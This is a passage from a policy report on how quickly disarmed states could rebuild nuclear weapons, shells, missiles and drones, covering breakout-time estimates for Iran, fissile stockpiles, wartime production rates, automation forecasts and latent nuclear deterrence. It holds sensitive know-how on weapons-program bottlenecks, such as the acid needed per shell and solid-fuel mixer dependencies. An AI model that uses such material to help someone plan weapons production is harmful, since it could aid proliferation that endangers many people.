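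These times apply to a state that already has all the plants it needs, has tested its processes, and has made and tested the non-nuclear parts. A state without those plants would take much longer. The times don't include assembly or moving the material. The agency uses them to decide how often inspectors must visit, so it has good reason to assume that a cheating state would be well prepared.

### Iran's breakout time

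For a state that enriches uranium, breakout time in the usual sense is

$$T = \frac{W}{C},$$

where *W* is the enrichment work still needed for one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium and *C* is the work its installed centrifuges can do in a year. A state can shorten *T* by adding centrifuges or by stockpiling partly enriched uranium, and the stockpile can matter more. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent. With enough 20 per cent uranium in stock, the centrifuges that Iran could use under the 2015 deal would have needed about six weeks instead of 13 months.

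*T* fell quickly from the deal's one-year margin once Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). In February 2023 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, told a House committee that it was about 12 days, as Good Morning America reported. Iran's programme had not shrunk between the two estimates, so the officials were probably using different assumptions. *JCPOA Five Years Later*, from the United States Institute of Peace, estimated that by May 2023 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for five weapons in three to four weeks. Two years later the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that *T* for one weapon was "probably less than one week".

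The estimated time to a finished weapon hardly changed. In 2015 US intelligence thought Iran would need about a year for the steps other than enrichment, which it could do at the same time, so *M* and *P* were both about twelve months. In April 2022, when *M* had fallen to a week or two, a State Department official still estimated about a year for those steps. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to build a weapon, but he did not explain his assumptions.

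For this reason the Congressional Research Service, like Levite and Dalton, distrusts breakout time as a measure of the ability to build a weapon. One official told it that the figure had helped negotiators set goals and helped the government win political support for the deal. The fall in *T* was still bad for Iran's rivals, because they lost most of the warning they could expect from the stage that inspectors watched. Any other warning would have had to come from intelligence on the less visible work.

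In June 2025 Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, and they struck the country again from February 2026. Outsiders can no longer work out *T*, because they know neither *W* nor *C*. Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought slightly more than 200 kilograms, enough for about five weapons, was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, or the condition of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced the day before the first attack.

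Iran would also have to dig out the material. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* predicted in June 2026 that this would take weeks if not months and require special machines and protective suits. The United States and Iran raised the possibility of diluting the material under IAEA supervision in a framework agreement that month, but this had produced no result when the Swiss site cash.ch published *IAEA*, a report on Iran's refusal to cooperate with inspectors.

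In August the Israeli news site ynet reported experts' warnings that Iran might still hold enough uranium for up to ten bombs (*Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026)). Experts cited in ynet's Hebrew edition thought Iran could still build a bomb in less than a year. That estimate fits the older estimates of *P*, but it assumes that Iran can recover the uranium and still has enough working centrifuges to finish enriching it. US intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

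### A state that kept its material

A former nuclear power would start with far more fissile material than Iran had. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. The next table divides the largest military plutonium stocks by 8 kilograms, the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium. Actual warheads may contain more or less, so the last column is only a rough ceiling.

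| Country | Plutonium in or available for weapons | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 88 tonnes | 11,000 |
| United States | 38.4 tonnes | 4,800 |
| France | about 6 tonnes | 750 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 tonnes | 400 |
| China | about 3 tonnes | 375 |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the nine nuclear powers had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, 9,745 of them in military stockpiles, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*. SIPRI bases its estimates partly on how much material each state has produced. It notes that the end of New START removed the official data on American and Russian deployments. Rivals would therefore begin any disarmament process less certain of the upper limit on each other's arsenals than they were a few years ago.

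If these states dismantled every warhead but kept the material, *M* would be close to zero. The United States also has 49.4 tonnes of plutonium that it has promised not to use in weapons. According to IPFM, most of it is still in weapon components. A government that had decided to break a disarmament treaty would probably break that promise too. The extra plutonium would raise the American ceiling to almost 11,000 significant quantities.

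Governments have recently become less willing to dispose of such stocks. The United States ended its programme for diluting and burying surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October. France has said it will use material from the weapons it retired in the 1990s to make new ones if necessary.

Once a country has the fissile material, how fast it can build warheads depends on whether it has working plants. Declassified figures show the US stockpile growing from 12,298 warheads in 1959 to 18,638 in 1960, an average of 17 a day, with the machine tools of the time. The government had spent more than a decade building the network of plants that made this possible. The United States now struggles to set up production of even 30 plutonium pits a year, so its quickest route would be to reuse the thousands it has in storage.

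Workers would still have to inspect the old pits and replace the parts that wear out or that the government had destroyed. Some warheads also need tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half about every twelve years, so if a state stopped making it, its supply would shrink. Governments have not published an estimate of how long a fully disarmed power would need for this work. A state that kept the other parts in good order could perhaps assemble its first weapons in days or weeks, while one that had closed its plants would probably need months.

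Tonnage alone is a poor guide to how fast a country could build nuclear weapons. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, over 5,500 significant quantities, but stores most of it in Britain and France. The IAEA inspects the plutonium held in Japan, and the country has no weapons plants. Levite and Dalton's estimate of "months" for Japan is therefore more credible than the one to three weeks in the IAEA's table, which assumes that such plants already exist.

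### What automation could shorten

Robots could build enrichment plants faster, but even an experienced company now needs years. In 2023 the European enrichment company Urenco announced that it would add eight cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) to its plant in New Mexico. The first began running in May 2025 and the sixth was complete in 2026, the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports. Urenco was expanding an existing site for commercial customers, so a government in a hurry might have moved faster. But a new plant would also need a building, trained operators and a supply of centrifuges.

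If automation had halved Urenco's time, the first new cascade would still have taken about a year, so faster construction could not bring the whole process down to weeks for a state without an enrichment plant. For a state that already has a large civilian plant, *T* could be a matter of days once operators had converted the plant from making reactor fuel, though inspectors might notice the conversion. Urenco's eight cascades, for example, will add 700,000 units of separative work a year, about 140 times the 5,000 needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

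The plutonium route has delays that faster machines cannot remove. Uranium fuel must spend time in a reactor before it contains useful plutonium, and the amount of plutonium depends on how much energy the reactor has produced. The used fuel is then so radioactive that operators normally let it cool before reprocessing it. The IAEA's estimate of one to three months for used fuel starts after the fuel has left the reactor, so it leaves out the time spent making the plutonium. Automation could help a state build a second reactor, but each reactor would still need time to produce plutonium.

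Neither mining nor electricity would delay a large industrial power for long. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is tiny beside the roughly 60,000 tonnes that the world mines each year, and a country with nuclear power stations may already have much more in stock. Modern centrifuges use little electricity, unlike the huge enrichment plants of the early Cold War. Mining or electricity could still slow an isolated state that had to open its own mine or repair a damaged grid.

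Automation could do more for *P*. For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), a study funded by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka spent a year interviewing and surveying specialists, and held a workshop, on how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The specialists thought AI could help with nuclear design, simulation, component manufacturing and supply chain management. But AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, or replace hands-on experience. Bajema and Zarka conclude that it does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear programme.

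The study records expert opinion about only the next five to ten years, and it notes that robots might eventually take over some of the hands-on work. Its reassuring conclusion applies mainly to a newcomer, for whom getting fissile material is the hardest part. A former nuclear power with tonnes of plutonium would also have tested designs, so its delay would come from plants, machining and checks on the finished parts. That work is closer to what AI and robots could speed up.

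In the earlier example, State B's delay fell from 60 days to 24 when software and robots did the design and retooling. State B most resembles a former nuclear power that kept its nuclear material, and even for such a state, 24 days is probably optimistic. Plutonium workshops need sealed equipment, trained staff and safety checks, so a country cannot quickly convert a car factory into one. A government that expected to rearm could build the workshops in advance and keep them idle, but this would alarm its neighbours.

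### When a programme is harder to detect

AI might also reduce the warning other states get, even if it never shortens the work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model this with two scores, one for how well states can hide a nuclear programme and one for how well others can detect it. Detection starts at 50, compared with 20 for concealment, and rises in two modest steps over ten years, because agencies have tended to improve their methods after a crisis. Concealment rises smoothly as AI improves, then levels off, because even excellent design tools cannot overcome limits on material and production. In the model, a state attempts a secret programme about once every twenty years, and every attempt has at least a 10 per cent chance of being discovered.

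The model gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one undetected breakout within ten years if the technologies that help a state hide its work double in capability every three years, the slowest case. The chance rises to 23 per cent if they double about every two years and 33 per cent if they double every seven months, the fastest case. It reaches 76 per cent in the fastest case if states also try more often once they see that hiding has become easy. A large early investment in detection almost eliminates the risk in the slowest case but barely changes the 33 per cent in the fastest. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments in the fastest case would do better to restrict the technologies or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

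Most of these results depend on when concealment overtakes detection, which takes about six years in the slowest case and about one year in the fastest. After that, nearly nine attempts in ten succeed in the model. The expected number of hidden breakouts is therefore about 0.045 for each remaining year, or 0.17 over roughly the last four years of the slowest case. Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores and growth rates that determine the crossing date, but they report that changing the starting gap by a fifth makes little difference. They check their rate of attempts against secret programmes that were discovered, so the check misses any that stayed hidden. They call the model a heuristic, so the percentages are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a breakout.

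The model is still relevant to the speed of rearmament, because a secret programme that takes a year and goes unnoticed for eleven months leaves rivals about a month to respond, as does an open one that takes four weeks. A former nuclear power's advantage would be harder to hide with AI if inspectors had counted its plutonium while it disarmed. But if it had secretly kept some material, it could rearm without the large plants that inspectors and satellites are best at finding.

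### Starting points from which weeks are plausible

The estimates in the table are for a first weapon or a small number of weapons. They assume that nobody attacks the plants and that the government has already decided to build.

| Starting point | Slowest stage | Could it take weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished parts, stored separately | Assembly | Yes. India and Pakistan were hours or days away in the 1990s |
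| Stored pits, other parts and working plants | Refurbishing old parts | Yes, for a first batch |
| Plutonium or pits, but closed plants | Reopening plants and remaking parts | Months today. Automation might cut this to weeks if the workshops are ready |
| Highly enriched uranium, but no proven weapon | Design, testing and fabrication | Several months to a year, although the material could be ready in days |
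| Civilian enrichment or reprocessing plants | Conversion and weapons work | Probably months, even with good automation |
| No material and no plants | Building plants and making material | No. Years today, and perhaps a year or two with much faster construction |

The closed-plant case matters most for disarmament, because a state that promised to give up its weapons might still keep its plutonium. Automation could then cut the time needed to rebuild from many months to weeks without changing the stock that inspectors count. Diluting the plutonium or putting it under international guard would probably lengthen that time more reliably than any limit on machine tools.

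A first batch is also much smaller than an arsenal. A state that wanted a thousand warheads would need plants that could process material and assemble weapons every day, and it would be exposed to attack while it built them. It would also need a way to deliver the warheads. Levite and Dalton note that a state with plenty of near-weapons-grade material might take longer to make a warhead that a missile can carry than to make its first device. Former nuclear powers have already designed such warheads, and bombers they kept for conventional war could carry the first few. If they had scrapped their long-range missiles, they would have to start producing those again too.

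## How fast drones, missiles and munitions could be rebuilt

Drones, shells and missiles need no material as scarce as plutonium, so a state that had scrapped them could start again with steel, motors, chips and explosives. Several governments have tried to quickly increase production of these weapons since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Their experience is good evidence of how fast output can rise, though most of the figures come from governments at war or from intelligence services.

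### Output since 2022

In July 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said his country was making 10 million drones a year and promised 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Many people had doubted his first pledge of one million. But TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* gives the 10 million as capacity, not actual output. Independent analysts think Ukraine built about 4 million drones in 2025 and will build 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*.

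Deliveries are growing faster than that. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that by October the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The agency may have taken over orders that army units used to place themselves, so the number of drones it receives is a poor measure of national output.

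Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence also claims Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to exhaust Ukraine's air defences, and that its missile production keeps up with its launches. The United States buys far fewer drones. One recent Pentagon order from a Ukrainian company was for 1,320 attack drones (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026).

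TechRadar's estimate that China makes about 2 million drones a year, mostly civilian, looks far too low. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025. If TechRadar were right, Ukraine, Russia and China would together account for less than half of these, even though Chinese companies dominate the civilian market. China has the largest industry, but outsiders know least about its output because Beijing does not publish figures for shells or missiles.

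Russia's output of artillery ammunition has risen even more steeply. Estonian intelligence estimates that it made about 7 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025, 17 times as many as in 2021. Dagens' *Russia not seeking peace* (2026) gives the same service's figures of 3.5 million for 2023 and 4.5 million for 2024. Output grew more than eightfold from 2021 to 2023, then doubled from 2023 to 2025. The first jump came from restarting idle production lines, and later growth from heavy spending on larger plants (Focus' *У РФ виробництво снарядів зросло у 17 разів*). The idle lines were, in effect, reserve capacity, but Russia still needed about two years to bring them fully into use.

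These figures are hard to reconcile with *Explosive growth* (Zayakin, 2026), which found from freight shipment records that Russian explosives production had only tripled. Russia may have refurbished old shells that already contained explosive or drawn on stocks, or the Estonian figure for 2021 may be too low. A treaty inspector who counted only finished rounds would also have trouble telling new production from repairs.

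American production has grown much less. In 2024 the Army set out to raise monthly output of 155-millimetre shells from 14,000 to 100,000 by October 2025, but by March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month (Peck, 2026, *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*). Russia was making about 280,000 howitzer shells a month in 2025. Ukraine produced very few shells two years ago and now makes about half of the million shells it needs each year (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem*).

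Missiles are the slowest weapons to replace. The United States used many of its interceptors and cruise missiles in the war with Iran. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that stocks of Tomahawk cruise missiles and of Patriot and THAAD interceptors will take three years or more to recover, and stocks of naval SM-3 and SM-6 missiles about two. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States had 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before the war and fired roughly half of them in the first 39 days. Lockheed Martin has agreed to raise production of THAAD interceptors from 96 a year to 400, but the Pentagon will not replace the ones it fired until the end of 2029 (Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*).

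### Why the speeds differ

Ukrainian workshops could assemble small drones by hand from civilian parts. Denain and Rivière note that production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began without any traditional factories and passed 2 million a year. Shells need forges, chemical plants and licensed filling lines. An interceptor also needs a rocket motor and a seeker, the sensor that finds the target, and few companies make either.

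A government with enough money can speed up almost any of these, but the time needed to build or convert a factory sets a lower limit. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes at best six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Today's conversions of large assembly plants therefore take about ten times as long as the 25 days of retooling in the invented example of State B.

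The Second World War shows how quickly a country can increase arms production once the factories exist. Denain and Rivière calculate that American tank production, with the whole economy redirected to war, multiplied by about 4.5 each year after mobilization, doubling every five or six months. American fighter production doubled about every eight months, and Soviet tank production about every thirteen. American and European shell production since 2022 has doubled only about every sixteen months.

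Funding a production line also does not guarantee that it will work. A contractor has delivered 1.5 per cent of the new 120-millimetre tank rounds that the US Army was due to receive between 2021 and 2026, as Peck (2026) reported in *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*.

### From nitric acid to shells

A shell needs a steel body, a fuze, an explosive filling and a propellant charge. Chemical plants make both the explosive and the propellant with concentrated nitric acid. If a country can make *B* bodies and *F* fuzes a day, has *A* kilograms of acid a day and uses *a* kilograms for each shell, its daily output is

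$$R = \min\left(B,\; F,\; \frac{A}{a}\right).$$

Making a kilogram of TNT takes at least 0.83 kilograms of nitric acid, and a kilogram of nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of gunpowder, takes about 0.6. A shell with 7 kilograms of each therefore needs at least 10 kilograms of acid. Suppose a country can forge 12,000 shell bodies and make 15,000 fuzes a day, and two plants each supply its ammunition industry with 50 tonnes of acid a day. That is enough acid for 10,000 shells a day, so using robots to forge twice as many bodies would not raise output. If one acid plant burned down, output would fall to 5,000 a day, and the country would make a million fewer shells during a 200-day repair.

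Estonian intelligence thinks the weakest points in Russia's munitions supply chain are concentrated nitric acid and melange, a mixture of nitric and sulphuric acids. Russia makes melange at a single plant in Berezniki, and concentrated nitric acid in Berezniki and Novomoskovsk. Fertilizer companies make enormous amounts of nitric acid, but most of it is too dilute for explosives. Cazalet (2026), in *Russia's munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer*, applies the same reasoning about weak points to Russia's whole munitions industry.

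Governments can ease some bottlenecks if they have time. Before 2022, Russia's gunpowder factories relied almost entirely on cotton cellulose from Central Asia. In 2023 they began making nitrocellulose from Russian wood and flax, which replaced part of the imports. That took a year or more, so a similar switch would help in a long war but make little difference in a race that lasted weeks.

### The missile-fuel mixers

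Solid rocket fuel starts as a thick paste of oxidizer, aluminium powder and a rubbery binder. Workers mix it under vacuum in large planetary mixers, whose blades spin as they circle the bowl. The workers then pour the paste into the motor casing, where it cures for days. A bubble or an uneven patch can make the motor explode, so an ordinary industrial mixer is a poor substitute. Only a few companies in the world make large planetary mixers.

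On 26 October 2024, Israeli aircraft attacked targets in Iran, including buildings at the Parchin and Khojir military sites where Iran mixed missile fuel. Israeli officials claimed that the attack destroyed about a dozen mixers and that Iran would need at least a year to replace them. Iran could still make missile bodies, guidance systems and warheads, but it could not finish a solid-fuel missile without fuel for the motor. If twelve mixers had supported fifty missiles a month, losing ten would have cut output to about eight a month.

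The length of the delay is much less certain. By June 2025, when Israel launched a far larger attack, its leaders were arguing that Iran was rapidly increasing missile production. Iran may have had spare mixers or found other ways to mix fuel, or one of the two Israeli claims may have been exaggerated. Iran also had liquid-fuel missiles, which do not need the mixers. The case shows how few machines a programme can depend on, but is weaker evidence that losing them stops production for a year.

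Other weapons depend on different parts. Small drone motors need strong magnets, most of which come from China, so a country cut off from Chinese suppliers could be unable to make motors even if it had plenty of workshops. Guided missiles use specialized chips, while cheap drones can often use the same chips as consumer electronics. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to be the first limit on drone production if output rises to hundreds of millions a year, but they think propeller production could expand fairly easily.

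Missile plants need skilled workers, because a mistake with explosives can kill people or ruin a batch. For ordinary robot assembly, Denain and Rivière think a company could train most of its staff while it built the factory.

### What automated weapons plants do now

Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons, announced a large factory near Columbus, Ohio, in January 2025. The plant, Arsenal-1, finished its first aircraft, an uncrewed jet called Fury that flies alongside crewed fighters, on 27 July 2026. That was 557 days after the announcement (Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*) and four months after production began (Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026)), which was fast for a Western aircraft plant. The production line could build up to 12 aircraft a month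 on three shifts, its manager told reporters (WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026)).

Output is still far below planned capacity. When the first drone came off the line at Anduril's Arsenal-1, the main hangar was unfinished and the second building was a shell, according to WVXU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). Anduril expects the completed site to make tens of thousands of autonomous systems a year, but not until 2035. It also expects to employ about 4,000 people there, and had passed 300 by October (J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026)). A factory that needs 4,000 workers is still far from fully automated.

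Anduril's cruise missiles may matter more for rearmament than its aircraft. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to buy at least 3,000 ground-launched Barracuda missiles over three years, the first due in the first half of 2027 (Soha, *7.000 tên lửa hành trình Barracuda sẽ xuất xưởng trong năm 2027*, 2026). If Anduril delivers them, it will make about 1,000 a year of a missile the Pentagon chose for its low price. A state that wanted to rearm quickly might gain more by designing simpler weapons than by using more robots to build complicated ones.

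A highly automated shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, shows that planned capacity can exceed actual output. General Dynamics was to run three lines there that could make parts for 30,000 shells a month. The Army spent $469 million on the plant, but in two years it had not produced any usable metal parts (CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026)). The Pentagon's inspector general found that the contractor had bought untested equipment. He expected the Army's three other plants to reach only 71,000 shells a month by September 2026 (ЦАМТО's *США не выполнили план по наращиванию производства 155-мм артиллерийских снарядов* (2026)).

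Faster factories might appear first in countries that already have many industrial robots. By the robot industry's count, China had about 2 million working industrial robots at the end of 2024, Japan roughly 450,000 and the United States a little under 400,000. Most weld car bodies or handle electronics, and an engineer must usually reprogram and refit them before they can make anything else. Russia has very few robots, yet it makes far more shells than the United States. Idle plants, cheap labour and state orders have so far mattered more than robots for such weapons. China's lead in robots would matter much more if software could switch them from one product to another in days.

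### Factories that build factories

Today a country that wants twice as many drones has to find more workers or take them from other jobs. Forecasts of an "industrial explosion" assume that AI and robots will remove this limit, since factories could make their own workers as well as machines. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers. Factories, mines and power plants then copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might double in number in days or weeks.

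Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for the second stage by a different method. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He asks how fast the whole set could grow if robots did all the work and owners reinvested all the output. If that growth rate is *g* a year, the doubling time is

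$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}.$$

His more technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, first assumes free labour and factories that run around the clock with normal maintenance, which gives *g* = 0.85 and a doubling time of about ten months. Adding the cost of robots and computers lowers *g* to 0.79. Higher mining and energy costs reduce it to 0.70, and construction and delivery delays reduce it to 0.59, so output doubles in about 14 months. If owners save only part of the output, the doubling time is closer to two years. He assumes no new technology except what automates the labour.

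Binder argues that raw materials, usually the first objection to such forecasts, would slow growth very little even if mining became much more expensive, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. He estimates that running out of the easiest metal ores would cut *g* by about 0.02. Oil is a more serious constraint, because building enough machinery to quadruple the economy would use up most of what is left. An economy running on solar panels and batteries instead would grow at about 0.45 a year, and one running on nuclear power at about 0.50. Growth would continue, but the doubling time would lengthen to roughly a year and a half.

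Output can double in less time than it takes to build a mine or plant, even when construction takes years, because owners can start several projects at once and make each one larger. In Binder's model, output doubles about every 17 months when buildings take two years to become useful, although a large share of the machinery sits idle in unfinished projects.

The case for fast rebuilding is weakest at the start. Binder thinks current AI is not close to doing all human work, and he expects total output to take several years to double even once AI can do it. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and robots, and electricity generation alone would need about four years to double the first time. Denain and Rivière find that existing suppliers of reducers, the precision gears in robot joints, could support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Even without counting robots that build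 robots, they think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped in 2027.

Davidson and Hadshar's third stage has much less support. Their argument for it relies partly on how quickly living things reproduce. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they carry over to AI, and recommends working out the engineering of each technology instead.

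Even the second stage would do little during a crisis, because an economy that doubles every year grows by only about 6 per cent in 30 days. It would speed up rearmament by building a much larger stock of factories beforehand, which could then be converted. Binder calculates that a country two years ahead would have four times its rival's production, and it could build up that lead without making any weapons. Only in the third stage could factories multiply within a single crisis. Output that doubled every two weeks would be more than four times as large after 30 days.

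### Which weapons could be rebuilt in weeks

The next table shows how long it would take to reach an invented target for each weapon at a reported production rate, assuming the production lines are already running. The last column shows the time needed for the same targets after industry has doubled three times, if output of each weapon grew in step. On Binder's estimates, those doublings would probably take more than five years after robots could do all the work.

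| Target | Rate used | Time now | Time with eight times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 small drones | 5 million a year (estimate for Ukraine, 2026) | 7 days | 1 day |
| 1 million howitzer shells in Russia | 3.4 million a year | 15 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 million howitzer shells in the United States | 36,000 a month | 28 months | 15 weeks |
| 150 Fury aircraft | 150 a year (claimed capacity) | 1 year | 7 weeks |
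| 400 THAAD interceptors | 96 a year | 4 years | 6 months |

Small drones are the only weapon in the table whose stocks a country could now rebuild in weeks, and only if it had kept its workshops and suppliers working. A country that had closed its production lines would first have to reopen them, which took Russia up to two years for shells. A country with no drone industry but a large electronics industry could probably start making drones in a few months.

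Under the forecast, the time to rebuild stocks of shells and cheap cruise missiles might also fall to weeks. Interceptors would probably still take months, however many factories there are, because their motors must cure and engineers must test their seekers. These estimates are more uncertain than they look in the table. A country might automate drone assembly long before it automates acid plants, and then the supply of acid would limit how fast it could build anything that carries an explosive.

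Independent counts of delivered weapons would be better evidence of faster rearmament than production capacity. A plant that switched from cars to missiles in weeks instead of six to ten months would be even stronger evidence, especially if it passed the Army's inspections at once. Outsiders could also watch orders for fuel mixers, new acid plants and the output of reducers. If a country's weapons production began to double every few months without more workers, the estimates in the third column of the table would be out of date.

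## Whether latent capacity deters attack

The ability to rebuild weapons quickly makes a country safer only if its enemies know about it and hold back because of it. No war has tested this in a disarmed world. But since the 1940s many countries have been able to make nuclear weapons and have not done so, and political scientists have looked for signs that this ability protected them. Other states had nuclear weapons throughout this period and often relied on them to protect these countries, so the record is only a rough guide to a scheme like Schell's.

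### How an unbuilt bomb might deter

The fullest theory is in Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024). Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, thinks there are three ways a country without nuclear weapons can use the prospect of getting them.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state without nuclear weapons threatens to build a bomb if a rival harms it, but not necessarily to use one. The threat has some force because a new nuclear power is harder to coerce or invade. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, said that whether his country had to start making atomic bombs depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann (2024), opens with Kukoč's warning.

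Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, because the country threatens to build a bomb and use it in the same war. Schell's idea that "factory would deter factory" is an early version of this strategy.

Deterrence by doubt depends on the enemy being unsure whether the bomb already exists. Before the 1991 ground war against Iraq, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device. Saddam had no bomb, though he had started a crash programme to finish one by April. Despite Schwarzkopf's worry, the coalition attacked on 24 February and freed Kuwait in four days.

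Waltz's objection to factories applies to all three methods, because an attacker may win the war or bomb the plants before the punishment comes. Building the bomb is expensive and alienates friendly states, which makes the threat to build it less believable. Talk of building one may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann therefore expects latent capacity to deter only under certain conditions.

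For latent nuclear capacity to deter attack, a country must be able to make fissile material, and others must know it. An enrichment or reprocessing plant shortens the time needed to build a bomb. Such a plant is also expensive and unpopular abroad, so building one shows that the government is serious. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb equally fast, but only Argentina had an active programme to make fissile material, and only Argentina worried other governments.

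For latent capacity to deter an attack, the stakes must also be high. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody would have believed that Japan might build a nuclear weapon in response.

Finally, the country should show restraint, for example by accepting inspections and not preparing a test site. Fuhrmann considers this essential for deterrence by proliferation, since a rival that expects the bomb anyway has no reason to hold back. But restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, which works only if rivals are unsure whether the country already has a bomb.

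A short sum puts the conditions together. Let *a* be the chance that a country gets the bomb if its rival attacks it, and *u* the chance that it gets one if the rival leaves it alone. *H* is the harm the bomb would do to the rival, and *G* is everything else the rival expects to gain from attacking, minus the ordinary costs of the war. The threat to build a bomb deters the attack if

$$(a - u)\,H > G.$$

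In the invented cases below, *H* is 100 and *G* is 20.

| What the rival believes | *a* | *u* | (*a* − *u*)*H* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country has plants that would survive, and is content without a bomb | 0.40 | 0.10 | 30 | Holds back |
| It has no way to make fissile material | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 | Attacks |
| It has plants that a few air raids would destroy | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 | Attacks |
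| It has plants that would survive, but is racing for a bomb | 0.40 | 0.50 | −10 | Attacks |

In the last row, the rival thinks an attack would make a bomb *less* likely, so the nuclear programme becomes a reason for war. If the rival also fears nuclear retaliation later in the same war, *H* is much larger, and a small difference between *a* and *u* may be enough to change its decision.

### What the plant data show

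To test the theory, Fuhrmann and several colleagues, including engineers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, spent years trying to list every enrichment and reprocessing site since the 1940s. They found about 250 in 33 countries, ranging from laboratory equipment to commercial plants. They asked outside experts what they had missed and checked the list against a declassified CIA survey from the 1970s. Fuhrmann cannot promise the list is complete and is least sure about recent years.

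In the test he describes in most detail, Fuhrmann measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change in a pair's voting after one member got a plant with the change in comparable pairs. Suppose a pair's similarity score rises from 0.50 to 0.57 after one country starts enriching uranium, while the score of comparable pairs rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The estimated effect is the extra 0.05, or 10 per cent of the starting score.

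Fuhrmann reports that when a country with plants had a restrained programme, its rival's foreign policy moved 8 to 12 per cent closer to its own for at least six years. When the country was racing for a bomb, the two moved 10 to 32 per cent further apart. Countries with plants and restrained programmes also had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build the bomb. Restrained countries allied with the United States eventually got more American troops. Countries racing for a bomb were less reliably safe from conflict and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

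Votes at the United Nations are an indirect measure of safety. A government can vote with a rival on decolonization and still plan to bomb it, so the result on crises is better evidence of whether latent capacity deters attack. The method also assumes that the two groups of pairs would otherwise have changed in the same way. Argentina and Brazil became friendlier in the 1980s while both were learning to enrich uranium, but both also returned to civilian rule in those years, which may explain the improvement. The bias can also run the other way, since a leader who expects a war may race for the bomb because relations are getting worse.

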